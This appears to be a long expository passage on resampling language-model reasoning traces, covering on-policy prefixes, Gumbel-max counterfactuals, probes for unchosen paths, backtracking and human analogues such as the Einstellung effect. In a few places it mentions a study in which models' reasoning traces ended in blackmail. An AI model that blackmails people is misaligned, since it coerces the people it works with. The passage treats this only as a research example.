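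To measure how often a model takes an alternative, or what one of its own sentences contributed, researchers need a prefix that the model wrote in response to the same prompt. Suppose that 60% of branches answer 41 after a researcher inserts "Maybe the overlap doesn't matter". If the model writes something equivalent in only one trace out of 200, it reaches 41 by that route in only 0.3% of traces. The 60% describes how the model responds to the sentence, without accounting for how often the model would write it.

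The prompt has to stay the same because plausibility depends on everything before the cut. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, the model had written every word of the copied reasoning, but some of those words may have been much less likely without the hint. The branches are therefore not a sample of how the model reasons without the hint.

Sampling a replacement sentence from the model keeps the text closer to what the model would write than inserting a handwritten one does, but a researcher who draws many samples can still find very unusual sentences. A doubt that appears once in 500 samples still counts as the model's own on-policy text, because the definition sets no minimum probability. Researchers should therefore report how many candidates they drew and how many they kept.

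An unedited prefix can have the same problem. If a researcher reads 1,000 traces and saves the strangest one, its branches are valid samples of what the model does from that point, but few ordinary runs will reach that point. In the blackmail study, for example, the original traces all ended in blackmail. Their branches are useful for studying how blackmail comes about, but estimating how often the model considers it would require prefixes drawn at random from ordinary runs.

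## Is a resampled branch what the model would have thought on that occasion?

Bigelow and colleagues describe forking paths analysis as a way to ask what other paths a system could have taken. It is harder to determine which path it would have taken. In the counting problem, suppose a run contains "There are 16 multiples of 6" and ends with 33. A researcher changes 16 to 17 and samples new branches. The branches show what the model tends to do after the altered sentence, but not how that particular run would have continued with nothing else changed, because the run also depended on the random numbers that picked each later token, and resampling draws new ones.

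*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and resamples the rest with new random numbers, the model might thank the user for asking and ask for their favourite colour. With the original random numbers, it might instead add that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first reply.

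### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Questions about association are about what occurs together, such as whether traces that contain "wait" end in correct answers more often. Questions about intervention are about what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

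Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that research on language models often uses the terms "intervention" and "counterfactual" loosely. They point out that an intervention yields only new samples, unrelated to the original one. By Pearl's definitions, the "counterfactual importance" that Bogdan and colleagues calculate measures the effect of an intervention, because both sets of branches use fresh random draws.

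Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, explain the distinction with a medical example. A trial can show how often patients survive with and without a drug, but not whether one patient who took the drug and survived would have died without it. Pearl's method for answering that question is to infer the unobserved factors from what happened, change the treatment, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. For a language model, the unobserved factors are the sampler's random numbers.

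### Sampling as fixed scores plus noise

Keeping the random numbers has a clear meaning only if there is a rule that turns probabilities and random numbers into tokens. The Gumbel-max rule adds noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t that maximises ln p(t) + g(t)

g(t) = −ln(−ln u(t))

Here u(t) is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every token at every step. The resulting noise, g(t), follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with probability exactly p(t). The output therefore has the same distribution as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in g.

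Take two tokens, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and suppose that the sampler picked A. This means that

g(B) − g(A) < ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The difference between two Gumbel draws is below x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.6 when x is 0.405. Now an edit to the earlier text lowers A's probability to 0.5. A wins only if the difference is below ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, which has a probability of 0.5. Every noise value that picks A after the edit also picked it before, so

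P(A after the edit | A before it) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83

A fresh draw would give A only half the time. If the original run had picked B, keeping the same noise would certainly give B again, because the edit only made B more likely.

Averaged over all the original runs, the two methods agree, since 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 0.5. Oberst and Sontag prove a general version of this result. Researchers therefore don't need the original noise to estimate how often a model does something after an edit, although reusing it can reduce sampling error because the original and edited runs then share the same random draws. The noise matters for claims about a single run, or about runs chosen by how they ended, such as the 20 blackmail traces from each model.

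Oberst and Sontag used single-case counterfactuals to check a computer-generated treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. Standard estimates had wrongly rated the policy above the one actually used to treat them. According to the researchers' model of the disease, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong because the disease model did not track blood sugar. Examining the case revealed this fault, which had not shown up in the averages.

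### Why the probabilities don't settle the question

The figure of 0.83 depends on the noise rule. A sampler could draw one number, u, uniformly between 0 and 1, then pick A before the edit if u is at most 0.6 and after the edit if u is above 0.5. This gives A the correct probability in both cases, 0.6 before and 0.5 after. A run that picked A before the edit would pick it again only if u were between 0.5 and 0.6, so the counterfactual probability is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. A sampler that used unrelated random numbers before and after the edit would give 0.5, the same as resampling. Depending on the rule, the counterfactual probability can be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

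The rule that gives 0.17 is perverse, because some runs switch from B to A after an edit that makes A less likely. Oberst and Sontag discuss an assumption called monotonicity, which excludes such switches and, with two options, fixes the answer at 0.83. They describe it as plausible but untestable, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

With more than two options, even ordinary rules can disagree. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, in which the observed outcome was number 2:

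| Outcome | Probability before the change | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 (observed) | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number falls. Outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, the same number falls in outcome 3's segment if the outcomes are listed in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but in outcome 4's segment if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. So the counterfactual outcome depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the outcomes.

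The Gumbel-max rule gives another answer. Its chance of repeating an observed outcome i is

1 / [ pᵢ × (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)) ]

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change, and the sum runs over the other outcomes. Here that is 1 / (0.25 × 5.2), so outcome 2 recurs about 77% of the time and outcome 4 replaces it in the remaining 23%. Outcome 3 can't replace it, because outcome 3 became less likely while outcome 2 did not. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. An observed outcome can give way only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own.

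The intuitive appeal of stability doesn't establish that a particular process is stable. Ravfogel and colleagues say they chose Gumbel noise mainly because of precedent, since it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

Counterfactuals are easier to determine for language models than for patients, because anyone with the sampler's code and the stored random numbers can compute what a run would have produced after an edit. But the result depends partly on the sampler. If two companies ran the same model with different sampling code, it would have the same tendencies on both services but different counterfactuals. It would be strange to call that a difference in what the model would have thought.

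### Keeping the noise in practice

Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler for two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Ministral. It saves the state of the random number generator at each step, so it can recreate the noise later with almost no overhead.

In their main example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. The story diverged after a few words when they used new noise. When they reused the old noise, it continued word for word until the original had "Lyra" and the new version had "she". Maeve then wished for her lost love and got a happy ending. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

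The researchers also ran a larger test with 2,000 questions that users had asked chatbots. For each reply, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the rest. Across the 4,000 altered replies, text generated with the old noise was closer to the original than text generated with new noise. This held for both models and at every sampling setting they tried, including top-p, which removes the guarantee of stability. With a sampler that lays tokens along a line, reusing the old noise still kept the text closer to the original, but less so than with Gumbel-max, so the choice of noise rule affects actual text as well as invented examples.

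The replies were short because the prompt asked for brevity. Reusing the old noise would probably be less useful for a long chain of thought, because the sampler ties each set of random numbers to a numbered step. If the same point takes one extra token in the altered text, all the later noise applies to different words than before. After a few such shifts, a branch with the old noise may be hardly more similar to the original than a branch with fresh noise.

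When the noise was not stored, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. For each step, their algorithm draws a total score for the chosen token and lower totals for all the others, then subtracts the known log-probabilities. This leaves noise that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of noise would have produced the same text, so a single text has a distribution of counterfactuals.

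They used this method to study changes to a model instead of changes to its text. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older language model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris and generated counterfactuals from the edited model. About 55% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

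Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had. The associations alone could explain the mention of the pope, because a sentence about Rome is more likely to include one. A counterfactual text includes all the later effects of the first changed word, so it doesn't isolate the edit's direct effect.

Token noise also has no meaning of its own. The random number that favoured "Wait" over "So" at step 212 doesn't encode a tendency to doubt, so reusing it at step 212 of a different text doesn't preserve one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by defining counterfactuals over high-level features of meaning instead of individual tokens. This seems closer to what people mean by "what would it have thought?", but someone has to choose the features, which the paper acknowledges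 can be difficult.

### What resampling can establish about one run

Although resampling doesn't identify the counterfactual, it does limit what it can be. Suppose 80% of branches end in blackmail after a certain sentence and 50% do without it. The original run contained the sentence and ended in blackmail. Let p₁ be the rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it. The chance that this run would not have ended in blackmail without the sentence is

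at least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, or 0 if that is negative

at most (1 − p₀) / p₁, or 1 if that is greater than 1

For rates of 80% and 50%, the limits are 37.5% and 62.5%. These limits hold for any noise rule, as long as the sentence doesn't affect the random numbers.

The limits are much closer together when a sentence has a large effect. With rates of 95% and 5%, the chance is at least 95%, so a researcher who finds a sharp forking point can reasonably say that it decided the outcome of that run. With rates of 52% and 50%, the chance could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. Small average effects, like many of those in the résumé experiment, therefore don't support a similar claim about any single application.

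### Were the other paths present in the original run?

The alternatives might still have left a trace in the network during the original run. In one sense they always do, because the model assigns "Wait" a probability even when the sampler picks "So". It is less obvious whether the activations also contain information about where "Wait" would have led.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this by having Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model, reason step by step through ten algebra word problems. They used forking paths analysis to estimate the outcome distribution at each token. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to predict that distribution from Llama's activations at the token. For comparison, they gave the same text to another small model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a probe on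 its activations to predict Llama's outcomes.

| Basis for the prediction | Error (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |

Zur and colleagues conclude that Llama's activations may carry information about its future outcomes beyond what is in the text. The comparison with Gemma supports this only weakly. Gemma's activations alone reduced the error from 0.85 to 0.19, almost 90% of the improvement achieved with Llama's. Most of the predictive information was therefore available to another model that read the same text. The remaining gap could reflect information specific to Llama, but Gemma is smaller and may have represented the text less well.

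The test positions also came from the same traces as the training positions. Outcome distributions usually change little between forks, so a probe could do well by recognising which stretch of a trace a token belongs to. Zur and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster. Ten problems are too few to show how general the result is.

In their second experiment, they tried to push the model towards a chosen answer. They averaged the activations from 500 solutions that ended in that answer, subtracted the average activations from 500 solutions that did not, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. In one problem, a shop sells a book at a 3% profit, but the model went wrong when it wrote that it would calculate the "loss". The push often led to the right answer when applied before that word, but almost never after it. Across positions in the trace, the push's success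 correlated moderately (0.57) with the probability that the model would give the chosen answer without it.

This suggests that the push works best while the model still has a real chance of reaching the answer, but it doesn't suggest that the model was considering that answer. The activations that best separated the two sets of solutions came from near the end, where the text had probably already stated an answer. The push may therefore have conveyed little more than "the answer is 3% profit".

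Other experiments have found information about outcomes that a model didn't reach. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied path-finding puzzles with more than one correct route. On short puzzles, a standard next-token model's internal states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't choose as with an unrelated decoy. On long puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that activations copied from a chain of thought into another run could produce the right answer even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one.

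### An encoded probability is not a considered alternative

Activations after sentence 2 of the counting problem might predict that 20% of branches will answer 41 because the problem resembles others in which the model makes mistakes, much as a weather forecast can give a 20% chance of rain without describing any particular storm. That prediction doesn't require the model to have represented the forgotten overlap, let alone compared a solution that subtracts it with one that doesn't. If the sampler had picked "Wait", the model might have recounted, but the later steps of the recount would have depended on tokens absent from the original run.

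*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that a model contains information about a possible future, that it works out that future, and that the information affects its choice. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A person turning left at a junction looks the same to an observer whether they compared both roads, followed a habit or applied a simple rule.

Sion also shows how a probe can appear to find an unchosen path. If there are only a few candidates, a probe that identifies the chosen path can find the unchosen one by elimination. If the prompt describes every path, the probe may be reconstructing the alternative from traces of the prompt. In Sion's first test, the probe got both members of a matched pair right only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the observed choice. A later version blocked the shortcut by changing which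 unchosen path continued while keeping the choice and the candidates' activations the same. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Sion warns that these failures don't show that models lack representations of unchosen paths, because a different probe might find them.

To show that a model considered an alternative path, researchers would have to change what its activations encode about that path, such as whether it leads to a dead end, and find that its choice changes accordingly. The steering experiment by Zur and colleagues doesn't do this, because it pushed the model towards an answer without changing what the activations encoded about the path to that answer.

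## How does a person's return to an earlier point differ from a reset?

Going back to an earlier point in a line of thought can resemble resampling from a saved prefix, except that a person usually remembers at least part of the path they abandoned, while a reset deletes everything after the cut. That memory can stop the person from repeating a mistake, but it can also keep drawing them back to an idea they meant to drop.

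### Returning to the same chess position

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), he describes a pattern he called progressive deepening. A player follows a possible move for a few turns, returns to the position on the board, may look at something else, and then follows the same move further. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon found this pattern in a transcript of one player's thinking. They divided the search into short episodes, each starting again from the position on the board.

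Suppose a chess player considers capturing a pawn with her knight but rejects it because her opponent's queen could then give check. Later, while studying a different move, she sees that the check would be harmless if her king stood one square to the left. She goes back to the capture and looks for a way to move the king first. The pieces haven't moved, but her second search depends on what she has learned since the first.

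Branches from one prefix are sampled independently, so the tenth can't use anything from the first nine. The model is exactly as likely to try the rejected capture as it was the first time. A program could add results from earlier branches to the prompt, but later branches would then start from a different prefix.

### When the first solution gets in the way

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Luchins (1942) gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several puzzles that used this method, participants got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The same method works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long method still used it, while people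 who hadn't practised nearly always used the short one.

Many of the practised participants then failed to solve a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. The long method gives 42 here, but 28 − 3 solves it in one step. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later puzzles, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, studied it by recording the eye movements of expert chess players. The players saw a position where they could force checkmate with either a well-known five-move pattern or a less familiar three-move one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When a small change to the position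 ruled out the familiar pattern, players of similar strength found the three-move solution.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of experts and novices on problems where the familiar move and the best move were in different parts of the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while some experts found the best move and gradually looked away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from it. People can therefore let go of a first idea, and this seems easier when the idea clearly fails than when it is second best.

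The effect doesn't require expertise or long practice. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) showed people three letters in the middle of a display and three more around them. The participants had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the others. They did better when the middle letters were scrambled than when they spelled a familiar word.

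A reset prevents fixation on a first solution written after the cut, because the model no longer sees that solution. But it can't remove a habit learned in training, which is closer to what Luchins produced with his practice puzzles. The Countdown model that Zhou and Li trained had almost stopped using some openings, and deleting its latest attempt would not bring them back.

### Information that people know is wrong

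Even an explicit correction doesn't return people to the state they were in before they heard the original information. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants could usually recall the correction, but many still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke.

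The correction worked better when it came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. This makes sense if people use the false information to fill a gap in the story. Without the paint and gas, people have no cause for the intense, smoky fire, and the old explanation is still the best one they remember.

Someone who rejects a step in their own reasoning may still use a conclusion they drew from it. Resetting a language model to a point before the wrong step removes both the step and the conclusion.

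### How a model goes back without erasing anything

A reasoning model can also return to an earlier step on its own in the middle of a trace. This in-context backtracking resembles a person's return more closely than a reset does. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from a later state of a problem to an earlier one. In the counting problem, this could mean returning to the point where the solver has counted only the multiples of 4.

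Only the state of the problem goes back. The model's own state is the whole text so far, and the model can only add to it. If s is the prefix, f the failed attempt and w the sentence that announces the return, the next text y comes from

after a reset: P(y | s)

after in-context backtracking: P(y | s, f, w)

The two distributions are the same only if the failed attempt and the announcement don't affect what the model writes next. The model may give the failed attempt very little attention, but nothing in an ordinary transformer ensures that it will.

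*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* describes parallel sampling, in which a model makes several independent attempts, as an implicit form of backtracking. Parallel sampling and explicit backtracking both explore alternatives, but only explicit backtracking keeps the failed attempt in the model's context when it tries again.

### One problem, three ways of going back

Suppose someone solving the counting problem finds 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and adds them to get 41. They check and see that 12 is in both lists, so they return to the point just after they counted the multiples of 4.

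A person who does this remembers that 41 is too high and why. She can subtract the numbers in both lists, or count only the multiples of 6 that aren't multiples of 4. She may also misremember the 16, or be so used to the idea of combining two complete lists that the second method doesn't occur to her.

A reasoning model might write "Wait, 12 is in both lists. Let me go back to the 25 multiples of 4." Its context still contains the count of 16 multiples of 6, the incorrect sum of 41, and the reason that sum is wrong. The model can copy the 16 without working it out again, but it could also copy the 41.

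If a researcher resets the model to the end of sentence 2, the text contains the problem and the 25, but no sign of an earlier attempt to finish. Two of the ten earlier branches from this point answered 41. If that is the true rate, each new branch has a 20% chance of making the same mistake, however often the model has already made it. The chance that at least one of three new branches answers 41 is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

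| Still available | Person who goes back | Model that writes "Wait" | Model reset to the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem and the 25 | In memory or on paper | Word for word | Word for word |
| The 16 multiples of 6 | Probably remembered | Word for word | Gone |
| The wrong answer, 41 | Probably remembered | Word for word | Gone |
| The reason it is wrong | Remembered, if noticed | Word for word, if written | Gone |
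| Chance of the same mistake | Higher or lower than before | Higher or lower than before | 20%, as before |

The model that writes "Wait" has the most complete record, but it doesn't always use it. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the intermediate states that models reach in long traces. One of its tasks is the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. When a model derived a state again, it had switched branches a median of 12 times since the original derivation. In 6.9% of the cases where a model abandoned a branch, that branch contained the solution the model itself found in the same trace.

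### How often does going back change the answer?

Most of the returns that models announce leave the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the time, the model kept its answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first possible answer accounted for 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

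These figures exclude backtracking before the first answer, when a model may abandon a bad approach. Many first answers are also right, so there is often nothing to correct. The study is better evidence that checks after the first answer seldom help than that backtracking is useless in general.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning, collected more than a million traces along the way, and had GPT-4o judge whether each one contained a real change of approach. A word like "wait" was not enough. Only 6.3% of the traces contained such a shift.

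| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In the paper's most striking comparison, which combines all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 16.4% of traces without a shift and 2.6% of those with one. The comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solves. The results for mathematics are more informative, though harder problems probably cause both more changes of approach and more wrong answers. Comparing traces of the same problem reduces the smallest model's gap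 from 18 percentage points to about 8. The advantage on crosswords also shrinks to 3 points and is no longer statistically significant.

Even within one problem, a model may change its approach because the attempt is already going badly. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Wrong traces contained more backtracking, often in bursts near the end, while a single early correction was often compatible with success. To measure whether going back helps, researchers could cut the trace just before the model does so and compare branches that go back with branches that don't. The importance scores that Bogdan and colleagues calculated for backtracking sentences don't show this.

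Asking a model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. A second draw under the original conditions would average the same 32.2%, so luck doesn't explain the gain, but some of it could come from longer reasoning. On crosswords, the gain was only half a percentage point.

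Models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text may differ. The small model that Cui and Ye studied had no written argument for its first answer in its context. Its accuracy was 34% higher when it reversed an answer. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The accuracy difference comes from comparing different questions, so it doesn't establish that the lack of text made the reversals more successful.

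### Does a failed attempt make the next one worse?

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw each reasoning trace as a graph and mark the steps in abandoned branches. Across ten reasoning models, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be right than other traces for the same question. The team then removed a failed branch from traces that had ended in wrong answers, which raised accuracy by roughly 8% to 14%. Replacing the branch with a summary helped less.

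This is fairly direct evidence that abandoned text can keep influencing a model, much as the paint and gas kept influencing readers of the warehouse story. However, the edited traces had all ended in failure. In successful traces, an abandoned branch may have ruled out a bad approach or supplied a useful number, so deleting it could do harm.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) examined this influence in agents, programs that let a model call tools such as a calendar or a file search. When a call fails, the program usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared the probability of the failed call before and after it appeared in the transcript. On average, the failed call's share of the probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

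Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. About 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text already in their context. Telling them not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Replacing the exact call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced the same errors. The models had been unlikely to make those calls, so the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 doesn't mean that failure makes models more likely to repeat their own mistakes. When a model makes an error itself, the error was often already its most likely choice. This explains why deleting the failed call and starting again worked worst in Gumaan's tests of complete tasks, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary transcript. The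 program always picked the most likely token, so the same context produced the same call. With random sampling, a reset would at least sometimes lead to a different call.

The larger models in each family copied less. Gumaan declines to predict how much larger models would behave, because the trend reaches zero anywhere from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which of the six models is excluded.

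Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a formula for the cost of keeping failures in context. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang applies this to a coding agent from Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would solve 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, and Yang concludes that the failed attempts made later ones much less reliable.

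The fit is weak evidence, because Yang chose p₁ to match the one number that the formula then reproduces. The data also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the agent always solves 71.5% of the problems, solves another 13.8% one time in three, and never solves the rest. Fresh attempts would then give 76.1% and 81.2%, with no harm from earlier failures. Two other agents that Yang discusses started fresh each time and also fell far short of the prediction for independent attempts. One reached 49.5% within five attempts instead of 86.7%. Yang attributes this to differences in difficulty between problems, which could equally explain Verdent's result.

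### One long search or several separate attempts

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares retries that include earlier solutions with attempts from scratch. The comparison used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems. For the same number of solutions, attempts from scratch did better.

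The team tested three explanations. The first was that separate attempts benefit from a vote or a selection at the end, but applying the same procedure to the retries didn't close the gap. The second was that longer contexts hurt performance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems without extra text and 63.2% after 32,000 tokens of unrelated code. The remaining explanation is that models explore less when they can see earlier solutions. With several earlier solutions in context, Gemini's reasoning shrank to fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and its programs became more alike. In one chain on a counting problem, Qwen3-14B gave almost the same wrong argument twice and answered 147 both times, when the right answer was 735.

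Seeing earlier solutions sometimes helped. A single new attempt by Gemini 2.5 Flash could be more accurate when the model saw its earlier solutions, but generating many such attempts and picking the best brought little further gain. When the team gave models the errors from every failed test, including tests that are normally hidden, retries caught up with separate attempts for two of the three models. The models saw their earlier solutions but not the full reasoning behind them, so these retries are only partly comparable to backtracking within a trace.

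Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking within a trace directly in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, training small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. Some models learned from complete records of a search program's work, including its dead ends, and searched the same way within a single trace. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, only one of which had to succeed. With equal computation, separate attempts worked better on Countdown and backtracking worked better on Sudoku.

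Part of the reason is the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so a fresh start discards little. The Sudoku puzzles began with about 20 of 81 cells filled. If a model fills each of the other 61 correctly 97% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about 16% of the time. Returning to the last doubtful cell preserves the correct work before it, which is also the main advantage of resetting to a late prefix.

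The result on Countdown also depends on what the backtracking model had learned. It imitated the search program, which solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and it made many of the same unnecessary moves. A model trained on shorter records that skipped one step of the search did about as well as separate attempts. After reinforcement learning, the original backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles. The comparison also relies on a way to recognise a right answer among many attempts, which is easy in these games but not in most reasoning.

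Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), letting models undo moves in a spatial puzzle raised the accuracy of some weaker models by 1.1% to 2.7% and lowered that of stronger ones by 1.8% to 5.8%. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that backtracking hurt performance on factual questions and helped on arithmetic with altered rules. A failed calculation can show a model which step to change, while a wrongly recalled fact gives it little information to use when it tries again.

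## Can a person's thinking be re-run from the same point?

To resample a person's thinking, an experimenter would have to restore everything in the brain that affects what comes next, which includes removing the memory of having already answered. No experiment does this, and an exact replay exists only as a thought experiment in philosophy. A person's mental state also changes by itself. The entry on cognitive variability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how a person's ability to reason and remember fluctuates over seconds, hours and months. Psychologists have approximated a reset by asking people the same question twice, and neurologists have observed patients who temporarily can't form new memories.

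### Guessing the same number twice

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. The participants didn't know they would be asked again. One group of 255 people had to give a second, different guess for each question right after finishing, and another 173 answered again three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone.

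In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 471 students who answered again immediately and 140 who did so after three weeks. The table shows the mean squared error in both experiments, where lower is better. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the typical distance in percentage points between a person's two guesses.

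| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Distance between guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 19 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 23 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 16 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 19 |

The gains are small in everyday terms. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, averaging a person's two guesses reduced the typical error from about 23.6 points for the first guess to 22.5 when the second guess came immediately, and from about 23.3 to 21.1 when it came after the delay.

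Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the right answer is 30%, guesses of 20% and 50% average to 35%, which is closer than either. In general,

squared error of the average = (error₁² + error₂²) / 2 − (guess₁ − guess₂)² / 4

The last term is the gain over picking one of the two guesses at random. It is zero when a person repeats the first answer and grows with the difference between the guesses.

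Evidence that the delay increases the gain is mixed. Measured against the first guess, the gain rose from 47 to 95 in the original experiment but only from 48 to 50 in the replication. Measured against the second guess, it rose from 131 to 164 in the original and from 73 to 121 in the replication, but only the replication's increase was statistically significant. Steegen and colleagues conclude that the effect of the delay needs more research.

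In both experiments, the gain measured against the average error of the two guesses was more than 40% larger after three weeks. This is the relevant comparison for dependence on the first answer because it reflects only how far apart the guesses were. But in the replication, the students who waited three weeks were also almost three years older on average than the other group, and they answered online instead of in a supervised room.

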